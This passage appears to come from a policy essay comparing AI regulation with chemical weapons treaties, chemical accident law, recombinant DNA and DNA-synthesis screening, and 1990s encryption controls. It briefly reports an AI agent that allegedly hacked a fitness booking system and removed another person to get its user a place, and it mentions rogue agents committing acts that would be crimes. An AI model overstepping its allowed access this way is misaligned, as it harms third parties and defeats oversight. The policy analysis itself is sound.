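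Weil's proposal faces the same difficulty before any catastrophe occurs. If the altered model causes only a brief power cut, a court must decide whether the near miss is evidence of the danger of publishing the model or of altering it. Punitive damages against the start-up would yield almost nothing. Damages against the developer would mainly discourage publication, which would also deprive harmless users of the model.

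Proposed laws divide liability between AI developers and deployers in different ways. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would treat deployers as developers if they substantially modify or intentionally misuse a system, according to Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI safety, published two model bills in July. One would treat developers as manufacturers unless a third party has substantially altered the model (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

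Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a bill that would keep the original developer of an AI system strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm from altered versions for five years after release. Deployers and users would be exempt. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The summary does not list an insurance requirement among the bill's key provisions. Without one, a developer that could not pay for the damage would have little more reason for caution than it has now.

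### The liability debate in Congress

The Trump administration says it prefers liability to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But legal experts doubted whether existing law was strong enough (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Few precedents show how careful a developer must be, or how a court should divide blame between developer and user.

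The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Weil warned agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, with nobody liable. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that judges probably won't fill this gap by imposing strict liability under current law if they regard AI as socially useful.

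Two proposals that autumn addressed harm by AI agents. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

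Trahan's rule would help most with harms that a developer can afford. In Australia, a user asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. Under strict liability, the person removed would not have to prove how the developer had been careless. But the rule would change little for the $10 billion firm that causes a trillion-dollar catastrophe, because the $10 million figure was already calculated as if the firm loses every case.

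The administration's opposition to new rules may matter less from January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats are preparing bills on company liability and on independent testing of advanced systems.

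## Chemicals, a general-purpose industry that can also make weapons

The chemical industry is the closest older example of a technology that is useful nearly everywhere but could also cause a catastrophe. Farms, hospitals, car makers and waterworks depend on its tens of thousands of products, a few of which can kill on a large scale. In April 1915 the German army released chlorine over the trenches at Ypres in Belgium. The gas came from dye manufacturers that already made it for civilian use. By the end of the First World War, gas had killed about 90,000 people.

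Governments could not confine the whole chemical industry to a few licensed sites, as they had with nuclear reactors. They wrote a treaty against chemical weapons and separate safety laws to guard against accidents. Both sort chemicals into tiers, so the strictest duties apply to a small part of the industry.

### A ban on purposes

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries it out.

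The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose rather than by a list. The treaty text published by OPCW covers every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons. This rule, known as the general purpose criterion, applies even to substances that nobody has invented yet.

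A waterworks may therefore keep tonnes of chlorine, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if a militia loads it into a shell. Under the clause about types and quantities, investigators can check whether what an owner holds fits its stated purpose. A laboratory might need a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but it would have difficulty justifying several tonnes.

The rules for tear gas also depend on purpose. The Convention allows police to use tear gas and similar agents against rioters but forbids using them as a method of warfare, and 137 member states have declared that they possess such agents. In 2024 Ukraine gave the OPCW a grenade and soil from a trench near the front line. OPCW (2025) reports that two laboratories separately found the tear gas CS in them, a result that would not have suggested a breach of the Convention if the samples had come from a city street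 after a riot.

### Three schedules and a fourth category

A ban on purposes does not tell inspectors which of the world's chemical plants to visit. For that, the Convention has three lists, called schedules. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* gives the criteria for each list:

- Schedule 1 is for chemicals that have served as weapons, or easily could, and have little or no other use.
- Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not produce in large commercial quantities.
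- Schedule 3 is for chemicals that have served as weapons, or could help to make them, but that industry may produce in large quantities.

A fourth category covers plants that make large amounts of unscheduled organic chemicals, because some of them could switch to making something worse.

The duties are lighter for chemicals with more commercial use. A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. In Britain, anyone who wants to make, keep or use certain very toxic chemicals needs a licence, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. For Schedule 3 chemicals, a site must make a declaration only if it expects to produce more than 30 tonnes of one in a year, according to the UK government's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025). Routine international inspections start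 at 200 tonnes.

Phosgene, a Schedule 3 chemical under the Chemical Weapons Convention, caused most of the gas deaths in the First World War. Today manufacturers use it to make plastics such as polyurethane foam. A plant that produces 20 tonnes a year doesn't have to declare it, one that produces 100 tonnes must declare it but gets no routine inspections, and one that produces 1,000 tonnes must admit inspectors. If phosgene were in Schedule 1, the limit of one tonne per country would shut down much of the plastics industry. The convention bans the use of any amount of phosgene as a weapon.

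### What inspectors can visit

At the end of 2024, member states had declared 5,502 facilities, of which 5,072 in 80 countries were open to routine inspection.

| Type of site | Declared | Open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Average interval at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
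| Other chemical production | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |

Inspectors compare a plant with its declaration and check that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there. At sites in the last two rows of the table, they must give five days' notice and finish within 24 hours. They took samples for analysis in only six of the 200 inspections in 2024. Of the 200, 11 raised issues that needed further attention, and 108 led inspectors to recommend fuller declarations.

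This is far looser than nuclear material accounting. Inspectors spent less than half a day per inspectable site that year, compared with about 11 days at nuclear sites. When the OPCW compared importers' and exporters' records of 807 large shipments of scheduled chemicals, 567 did not match. Most of the mismatches are probably clerical, but among so many, a diverted shipment would be hard to notice.

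The Convention also lets any member request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The host cannot refuse, although it can protect unrelated secrets. By the end of 2024 no government had requested one. A government that did so would have to accuse another in public, perhaps reveal its intelligence sources, and risk embarrassment if inspectors found nothing.

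### Seveso, Bhopal and the quantity on site

The treaty does not cover accidental releases from chemical plants. In July 1976 a plant near Seveso, north of Milan, released a cloud containing dioxin. Nobody died immediately, but nearly 200 people, mostly children, developed a severe skin disease, and the authorities slaughtered tens of thousands of animals. In 1982 European governments agreed on common rules for such plants, known as the Seveso Directive.

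A much worse accident followed in Bhopal, India, on the night of December 2, 1984. Water got into a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide factory, and toxic gas spread over the city while people slept. The first official count was 2,259 deaths. The Indian government later put the number at 5,295, while Amnesty International estimates more than 22,000. The figures vary so widely partly because families buried or cremated many victims before anyone recorded them, and partly because Amnesty's estimate includes people who died of their injuries years later.

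The factory belonged to an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, which settled the claims in 1989 for $470 million. That was less than $1,000 for each of the more than half a million people whose injuries the authorities eventually recognised. A company that expects to pay so little for a disaster has a weak financial reason to prevent one.

The European rules apply before an accident and depend on how much of a dangerous substance a site may hold at any one time. Most substances have a lower and an upper threshold.

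| Substance | Lower threshold (tonnes) | Upper threshold (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonia | 50 | 200 |
| Chlorine | 10 | 25 |
| Phosgene | 0.3 | 0.75 |

An operator holding more than the lower threshold must notify the authorities and have a policy for preventing major accidents. Above the upper threshold, it must also submit a safety report, prepare an emergency plan and tell the neighbours what to do in an accident. The stricter duties start at 150 kilograms for methyl isocyanate, and the tank at Bhopal held more than 250 times that amount.

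A company could otherwise avoid the rules by keeping each substance just below its threshold, so the directive adds up similar hazards. The lower-tier duties apply if

(quantity of A / threshold for A) + (quantity of B / threshold for B) + … ≥ 1

A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia is below the lower threshold for each chemical, but the rules still apply because 6/10 + 25/50 is 1.1, which is more than 1. The stricter duties do not apply because the same sum with the upper thresholds is 0.37.

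The threshold for phosgene is much lower here than in the Convention because an army would want many tonnes, whereas a leak of a few hundred kilograms next to a housing estate could be deadly.

The directive covers about 12,000 sites in the European Union, which have around 30 major accidents a year, enough for regulators to learn from. In 2001, for example, a store of reject ammonium nitrate exploded in Toulouse and killed 31 people. Two years later the EU added a category for such material, with a lower threshold of 10 tonnes.

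A list can still leave out something dangerous. In 2013 ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, and killed 15 people. The federal accident-prevention programme covered the depot's ammonia tanks, but ammonium nitrate was not on its list. A "general duty" clause in American law also requires operators to handle any extremely hazardous substance safely, in any quantity. Like the general purpose criterion, it applies to substances that a list omits, but it does little to help officials identify which sites to inspect.

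### The declared stockpiles are gone

Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the OPCW has verified the destruction of all of them. The United States finished last, in July 2023, 16 years after its original deadline. Countries also declared 97 weapons factories. They destroyed 74 and converted the other 23 to peaceful use. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention notes that destroying the chemicals safely was much harder and more expensive than expected.

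Chemical weapons were easier for the United States and Russia to give up than nuclear weapons. Troops with masks and protective suits can survive a chemical attack, the wind can blow the gas back at the attackers, and both countries kept their nuclear weapons. No treaty has eliminated those, although one signed in 1987 eliminated the two countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

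### Syria, Novichok and Aum Shinrikyo

The OPCW can only verify the destruction of weapons it knows about. Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed roughly 1,400 people. By the following year, the OPCW had verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) points out that President Bashar al-Assad nevertheless continued to use chemical weapons. Some of these attacks used chlorine, which is not on any schedule, so they counted as chemical attacks under the treaty only because of the general purpose criterion.

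Inspectors soon realised that Syria's declaration was incomplete. Syria amended it 20 times, adding a weapons factory, four research sites and activities involving six more chemical agents. Of the 26 issues that inspectors raised from 2014 onwards, 19 were still unresolved when Assad fell in December 2024.

The new government cooperated. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) describes the discovery of a significant hidden arsenal, which according to the United Nations included rockets of the type used at Ghouta. In August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). Inspectors had rightly doubted Syria's declaration for a decade, but the weapons were found only after the government changed. The work is unfinished, and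 Koblentz warns that the United States has stopped funding it.

The Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists developed in secret, exposed a different weakness. None was on a schedule in March 2018, when attackers used one against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. Skripal survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after handling a discarded bottle of it. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denies involvement. Six months before the attack, the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of Russia's entire declared stockpile. The attack was illegal under the general purpose criterion, but Novichok agents did not join Schedule 1 until June 2020. Two months later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that was still not on the list.

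The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, and its inspections might not have helped even if it had been, since they focus on plants that produce many tonnes a year. The cult worked in secret and bought supplies through front companies. Stopping such a group is mostly a job for police, which is one reason the Convention requires member states to write its prohibitions into their criminal law.

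Aum Shinrikyo had tens of millions of dollars and trained chemists, but it failed to make sarin on the industrial scale it had planned, and the sarin it used on the subway was impure. The difficulty of the chemistry probably saved many lives. An AI model that gave competent help with such work would weaken that protection without changing the supply of any chemical.

### Whether AI capabilities can go on a schedule

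*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses the Convention as one model for a system that could halt the training of very powerful AI. The system would treat computing power much as the Convention treats the ingredients of chemical weapons. Countries would declare their data centres, a global register would track advanced chips, and governments could request challenge inspections of suspicious sites. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that the OPCW's methods make it difficult to hide a weapons programme. The Syrian case only partly supports this, because inspectors detected gaps in the country's declaration but could not find the weapons while Assad was in power. Governments might also be as reluctant to request challenge inspections of data centres as they have been with chemical plants.

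Inspectors can count chips, as they can chemicals, but a model's capabilities are harder to put on a list. A laboratory can determine whether a sample contains phosgene, a second laboratory can confirm the result, and phosgene's toxicity does not change. When testers assess whether a model can help a beginner make a pathogen, the result depends on what the beginner already knows, which tools the model can use and how hard the testers try. The result may also change after release, as people find better ways to use the same model.

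Schedules also work because dangerous and useful chemicals are often different substances. Very few people need nerve agents, so Schedule 1 can be very strict without burdening industry much. A general-purpose AI model can help both chemistry students and poisoners, so strict limits on it would affect both. Separate tiers would suit specialised models better. If a developer trained a model only to design toxic molecules, governments could restrict it severely without affecting others much.

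Regulating by quantity is also harder for AI. The Convention can exempt small producers because a small amount of most chemicals can do only limited harm, but a single copy of an AI model has all of its capabilities. Compute thresholds instead create tiers based on the amount of computation used in training, but developers keep learning to get the same capability from less computation. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore suggest lowering the threshold whenever a new model matches an older one's test results with less computation.

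Such revisions would have to be fast. The Novichok agents were not listed until 27 months after the Salisbury attack. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a threshold left unchanged for that long would be about ten times too high.

The general purpose criterion would be easier to apply to AI than the schedules. In 2022 the chemist Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that drug-discovery software, set to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it, had suggested 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in less than six hours. Regulators could not list molecules that quickly, but anyone who made one as a weapon would already be breaking the Convention's ban. A similar law for AI could prohibit supplying or using any model for a forbidden purpose, without listing capabilities.

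The clause about types and quantities could have an equivalent for AI too. A company that rents out a model could check whether requests fit the customer's stated business and, for example, investigate a paint manufacturer that kept asking about nerve agents. This would not work for downloaded models.

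## Genetic engineering from the Asilomar meeting to DNA order screening

The scientists developing genetic engineering asked for restrictions before it had hurt anyone, whereas governments banned chemical weapons after gas had killed tens of thousands of soldiers.

By 1973 biologists could cut a gene out of one organism and splice it into the DNA of another. They usually put the resulting recombinant DNA into *Escherichia coli* (E. coli), a bacterium that copies the added gene each time it divides. The method has since become a basic tool of medicine, farming and industry. But E. coli lives in the human gut, and some of the first biologists to use the method wondered what would happen if altered bacteria escaped.

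### The pause of 1974

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into E. coli. Colleagues objected, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of work. The first was giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have. The second was combining DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, with DNA that can copy itself inside a cell.

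The letter had no legal force, yet no violation came to light. Few laboratories could do the experiments at the time, and the signatories included leaders of the field, whose opinion mattered to anyone who wanted a grant or a publication.

### Matching containment to risk

In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast to decide what should replace the pause. They disagreed about the danger, which nobody had measured. One evening, lawyers warned them that a scientist whose experiment made people ill could face ruinous lawsuits. By the end, they broadly agreed that most work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk, and that a few experiments should wait.

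The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which distributes most federal money for life sciences research, turned this principle into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines combined physical barriers with biological ones. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory following standard safe practices, to P4, a sealed facility with airlocks and showers. Biological containment relied on weakened bacteria. EK1 meant E. coli K-12, a laboratory strain that survives poorly in the gut. EK2 meant a strain altered so that no more than 1 in 100 million cells would survive or pass on the added DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 meant a strain that had been shown to meet the EK2 standard in animal tests.

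The table gives the usual requirements for putting random pieces of an organism's DNA into E. coli K-12.

| Source of the DNA | Containment required in 1976 |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with E. coli | P1 and EK1 |
| Fish and frogs | P2 and EK2 |
| Mice and other non-primate mammals | P3 and EK2 |
| Humans and other primates | P3 and EK3, or P4 and EK2 |

Requirements were strictest for primate DNA because any virus hidden in it seemed the most likely to infect people.

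Testers can verify a limit of 1 in 100 million because bacteria are small enough to test in very large numbers. By the rule of three, a tester who finds no survivors among 300 million cells can rule out a higher rate with 95 percent confidence. About a third of a millilitre of dense culture contains that many cells. Reactor regulators would need thousands of years to collect comparable evidence. EK3 also required animal tests because conditions in a gut may differ from those in a test tube.

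### Why the rules loosened

Evidence soon came from volunteers who swallowed E. coli K-12 and cleared it from their bodies within days. In 1977, infectious disease specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that adding foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn the strain into an epidemic pathogen. Biologists also discovered that year that most animal genes contain interrupting sequences that bacteria cannot remove, so an animal gene spliced directly into E. coli would rarely produce a working protein.

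NIH scientists then tested one of the feared cases. Under maximum containment, they put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into E. coli and gave the bacteria to mice. The mice that swallowed the bacteria did not become infected, and the bacteria were far less infectious when injected than the virus itself.

NIH exempted many experiments from the guidelines in 1979 and moved most work with E. coli K-12 to the lowest level of containment soon afterwards. By 1982 it had dropped the remaining outright bans, although a few kinds of experiment still needed special review. The guidelines remain in force, and local committees oversee the work. Since 2013 the guidelines' title has included synthetic DNA.

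### Caution or overestimate

The organisers overestimated the danger from E. coli K-12, and no one has traced an outbreak to the kind of experiment they postponed. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later regretted it and thought scientists had frightened the public over nothing.

The containment rules hindered research more than the pause, which lasted only seven months. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to work at a military laboratory in England because it had no suitable P4 facility at home. The attempt failed because rat DNA had contaminated the samples. Genentech won the race with a gene that its partners had built chemically, which did not require such strict containment. Its insulin went on sale within a decade of the first gene-splicing experiments, so the rules cannot have held up the technology for long.

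In 1974 nobody had the evidence that later justified relaxing the rules. Getting that evidence was worth a short delay and some expensive laboratories, especially since bacteria, once released, might have been impossible to recall. The rules proved stricter than necessary, but the harm was limited because NIH had attached them to its grants and could revise them itself. Congress debated several bills on recombinant DNA in the late 1970s and passed none. If it had written the 1976 containment levels into law, relaxing them would have required another vote.

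The evidence was mostly about one weak strain of bacteria, though, so it offers little reassurance about viruses that already infect mammals. In 2011 two teams reported altering bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, and flu researchers paused such work for a year. The argument over this kind of research has continued since. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the NIH director as saying that a new federal policy treats some categories of research as too risky to pursue.

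### What Asilomar left out

The Asilomar organisers kept biological warfare off the agenda. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after the meeting, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly expanded its weapons programme. Scientists in the programme used genetic engineering to try to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. The meeting's precautions could not have helped, because they were meant for researchers who wanted to prevent organisms from escaping.

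The 1976 guidelines also left out most of private industry, because they bound only institutions that took NIH money. Genentech, which had opened two months earlier, took none. No federal law required private laboratories to comply, but most companies said they would do so voluntarily, and some cities made the guidelines compulsory. Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA work for several months in 1976 and then passed its own ordinance.

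### From laboratories to suppliers

By the early 2000s, thousands of laboratories around the world were working with recombinant DNA. Many now ordered some genes instead of splicing every one themselves. They emailed the sequence to a company, which built the DNA chemically and mailed it back.

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the concern about companies that make DNA to order to 2002, when researchers in New York made infectious poliovirus from published sequence data and commercially available DNA. Until then, governments had tried to keep dangerous viruses from the wrong people mainly by controlling samples. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter had a small, harmless piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London.

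Suppliers were a natural place for a check because they were far fewer than their customers and saw every order. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, call synthesis the key chokepoint, since it is where a sequence on a computer becomes physical material. (Nucleic acids are DNA and its close relative RNA.)

This also makes screening useful against misuse of AI, because a supplier can stop a dangerous order whether the customer got the idea from a textbook or from a model running on a private computer. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers and scientists in asking Congress to require screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Vermeer suggests that the way governments handled genetic engineering might suit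 AI that is easy to obtain but could do great harm. That seems right for harms that need a physical ingredient, but fraud and hacking don't need one, so no supplier can prevent them by refusing an order.

### How a supplier screens an order

A supplier first confirms who the customer is. Software then compares the order with databases of known sequences, looking for "sequences of concern", which come from dangerous pathogens or toxins or contribute to the harm they do. Most orders match none and go straight to production. If an order does match, an expert reviews it, and the supplier asks whether the customer belongs to a genuine laboratory and has a legitimate use for the material. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the supplier refuses the order and may report it to the authorities. Suppliers also keep records in case investigators need them.

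*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds broad agreement on this approach, including that all customers should prove their identity but only those ordering sequences of concern should have to justify their work.

Deciding which sequences belong on the screening list is harder. In 2010 the US National Academies concluded that scientists could not yet predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. Early American guidance therefore used existing lists of regulated pathogens and toxins. Later versions added harmful sequences from unregulated organisms, which covers more of the danger but requires more judgement. Both the list and customers' designs are sensitive, so SecureDNA, a free screening system, compares them in encrypted form.

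Expert review is the expensive part of screening DNA orders. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, its software wrongly flags 1 percent of them, and each takes $100 of an expert's time to clear. The reviews cost $100,000, or $1 per order. That is 0.5 percent of the price of a $200 order but 10 percent of the price of a $10 order, so the relative cost of screening rises as DNA gets cheaper.

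This led to what the journal *Nature* called a "standards war" in 2009. One group of companies had drafted a code that required experts to review suspicious orders. Two of the largest manufacturers proposed a cheaper, fully automatic check against a fixed list, but withdrew it within months after critics called it too weak. Five companies, including those two, then formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen sequences and customers.

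### The American rules after May 2025

In 2010 the United States issued the world's first national screening guidance, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. The guidance was voluntary. A 2023 revision extended it to more kinds of nucleic acid and to makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory produce its own DNA.

In 2024 the Biden administration went further with a framework that would have required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders. Suppliers would have attested to their own screening, since officials had not yet produced a way to verify it. The first stage was due to begin on April 26, 2025. President Trump had already revoked the order behind the framework, and on May 5 he told officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. He also asked for a strategy to extend screening to research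 without federal funding.

The deadline passed with no replacement. Researchers told Epstein and colleagues that they no longer knew which rules to follow, because it was unclear whether the 2023 guidance still applied. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) complained that more than 400 days after the order, nobody could tell whether a new framework existed.

The White House issued its DNA screening policy on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, describes the main requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic nucleic acids and benchtop synthesisers from approved suppliers. Suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, using screening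 that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The biggest change from 2024 is that suppliers can no longer just vouch for themselves. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, while NIST sets the standards and tests screeners against them. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. In December 2006, almost 21 years earlier, a federal advisory board recommended tying research money to the use of compliant suppliers.

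### The law in Britain and the European Union

| Jurisdiction | Measure | Who would have to comply | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy, November 2026 | Federally funded life scientists and their suppliers | Issued, with full effect in October 2027 |
| United States | Senate bill S. 3741 | All companies selling synthetic nucleic acids or benchtop synthesisers in the country | Pending in Congress |
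| United Kingdom | Screening guidance, October 2024 | Nobody | Voluntary |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed December 2025 | All businesses making or selling synthetic nucleic acids in the EU | Not yet law, with adoption expected in 2027 |

The British guidance resembles the American guidance of 2023. It advises suppliers to ask customers to update their details every 18 months, and advises both suppliers and customers to keep records of sensitive orders for at least three years. Suppliers face no penalty for ignoring the guidance, though other laws on dangerous pathogens still apply.

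Like S. 3741 in the United States, the EU proposal would apply regardless of who funded the research. It would also cover benchtop synthesisers. National authorities would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5 percent of their worldwide annual revenue, according to Mehta and Hopkins.

China has no national screening policy, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the industry consortium. An international technical standard for screening was published in 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that no country has to adopt it.

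### Suppliers and machines outside the rules

Like the guidelines of 1976, the new American policy binds only those who receive federal money. Companies and individuals without it can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen all orders, but a supplier with only private customers can save money by not screening.

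S. 3741 would close much of this gap, and the House has its own bill. Neither had become law by early December, and both will lapse if the current Congress ends in January without passing them. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that Americans buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA. A law covering the whole American market would also require foreign suppliers to screen orders from Americans, so it might affect about half of all orders worldwide.

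Benchtop synthesisers weaken the chokepoint because their owners can make DNA without ordering it from a supplier. The new policy requires new machines to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy, relays a warning from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University about the many machines already in laboratories, which the requirement does not cover. The policy encourages but does not oblige manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins.

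Tests have also found weaknesses among suppliers that do screen. In 2024 researchers reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had been willing to fill test orders that the researchers believed should have raised concerns. Twelve of the 36 belonged to the industry consortium, which called the study misleading because the suppliers knew the orders were connected to prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The objection is fair if the result is treated as a failure rate for orders from strangers, but it also suggests that a respected affiliation strongly influences whether suppliers fill an order.

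In 2025 a team that included scientists from Microsoft and several DNA companies found that some screening software missed harmful sequences. After an update, the software caught all but 3 percent of them. NIST's planned tests could find such gaps regularly, but Congress has not guaranteed the funding this work depends on.

### Whether screening is worth the cost

Epstein and colleagues describe three views of DNA order screening among specialists. Some consider it largely for show, because research institutions already oversee their own laboratories. Others value it mainly as protection for the industry, which would suffer badly if someone used mail-order DNA in an attack. A third group expects AI and cheaper biotechnology to enable more people to engineer a pandemic, and wants universal screening.

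*Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026), which supports compulsory screening, cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Any such figure depends on how many attacks screening would prevent, and there is no record to base that estimate on. If screening prevented a tenth as many attacks as assumed, the benefit would be about 35 pence for every £1 spent.

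Screening DNA orders is cheap compared with most measures against a possible pandemic, and it leaves nearly all researchers free to work as before. Gronvall considers it necessary but only one measure among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would also help in a natural epidemic.

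## Encryption, where controls on a digital technology were abandoned

From the 1970s until 2000, the US government tried to control the spread of strong encryption, even though people can copy software without going through a supplier that could refuse their order, as a DNA supplier can.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Before the 1970s it had almost no commercial use. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, did not want other countries to have encryption it couldn't break. American law therefore listed encryption as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles.

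In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two strangers to agree on a key even if someone is listening to everything they send. This was the start of public-key cryptography, which later made it practical to send a credit card number to a shop on the internet. Vermeer recounts that the NSA tried to stop the National Science Foundation from funding such research and told an engineering society that a conference on cryptography would break the arms export rules. After Congress held hearings, the NSA began talks with academics in 1979 that led to an agreement letting it review some research for security risks. Vermeer thinks the controls worked while this agreement lasted.

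### What the controls required

Americans could use any encryption within the United States, but a company needed a licence to sell it abroad, and the NSA reviewed the product first. Approval depended largely on the length of the key. An attacker can always try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. From 1992 the government quickly approved most mass-market software with 40-bit keys, while stronger products faced a much stricter review.

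In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, showed how weak short encryption keys were by building a machine for less than $250,000 that tested about 90 billion keys a second.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | More than 10^20 years |

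Attackers could break a 40-bit key without a special machine. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one from the Netscape web browser in eight days, using spare time on ordinary workstations and a few larger computers.

The Clinton administration offered a compromise in April 1993. Telephones could have strong encryption if they used the Clipper chip, to which the government would hold the keys. Each chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies each kept half of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's permanent key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could collect both halves, decrypt the block and listen.

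Clipper was voluntary, and hardly anyone outside the government wanted it. In a 1994 poll for *Time* and CNN, 80 percent of Americans opposed it. Foreign customers had even less reason to buy a phone whose keys the US government held. That same year, the cryptographer Matt Blaze found that a user could defeat the wiretap by sending a fake block of data. The receiving chip checked the block with only a 16-bit number, so a fake would pass after about 65,536 attempts on average, which took less than an hour.

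### How the controls collapsed

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. Someone put it on the internet, and it was soon in use abroad. The Customs Service began investigating Zimmermann in 1993 for exporting a munition without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. A conviction might have frightened other programmers, but it could not have removed the copies already in circulation.

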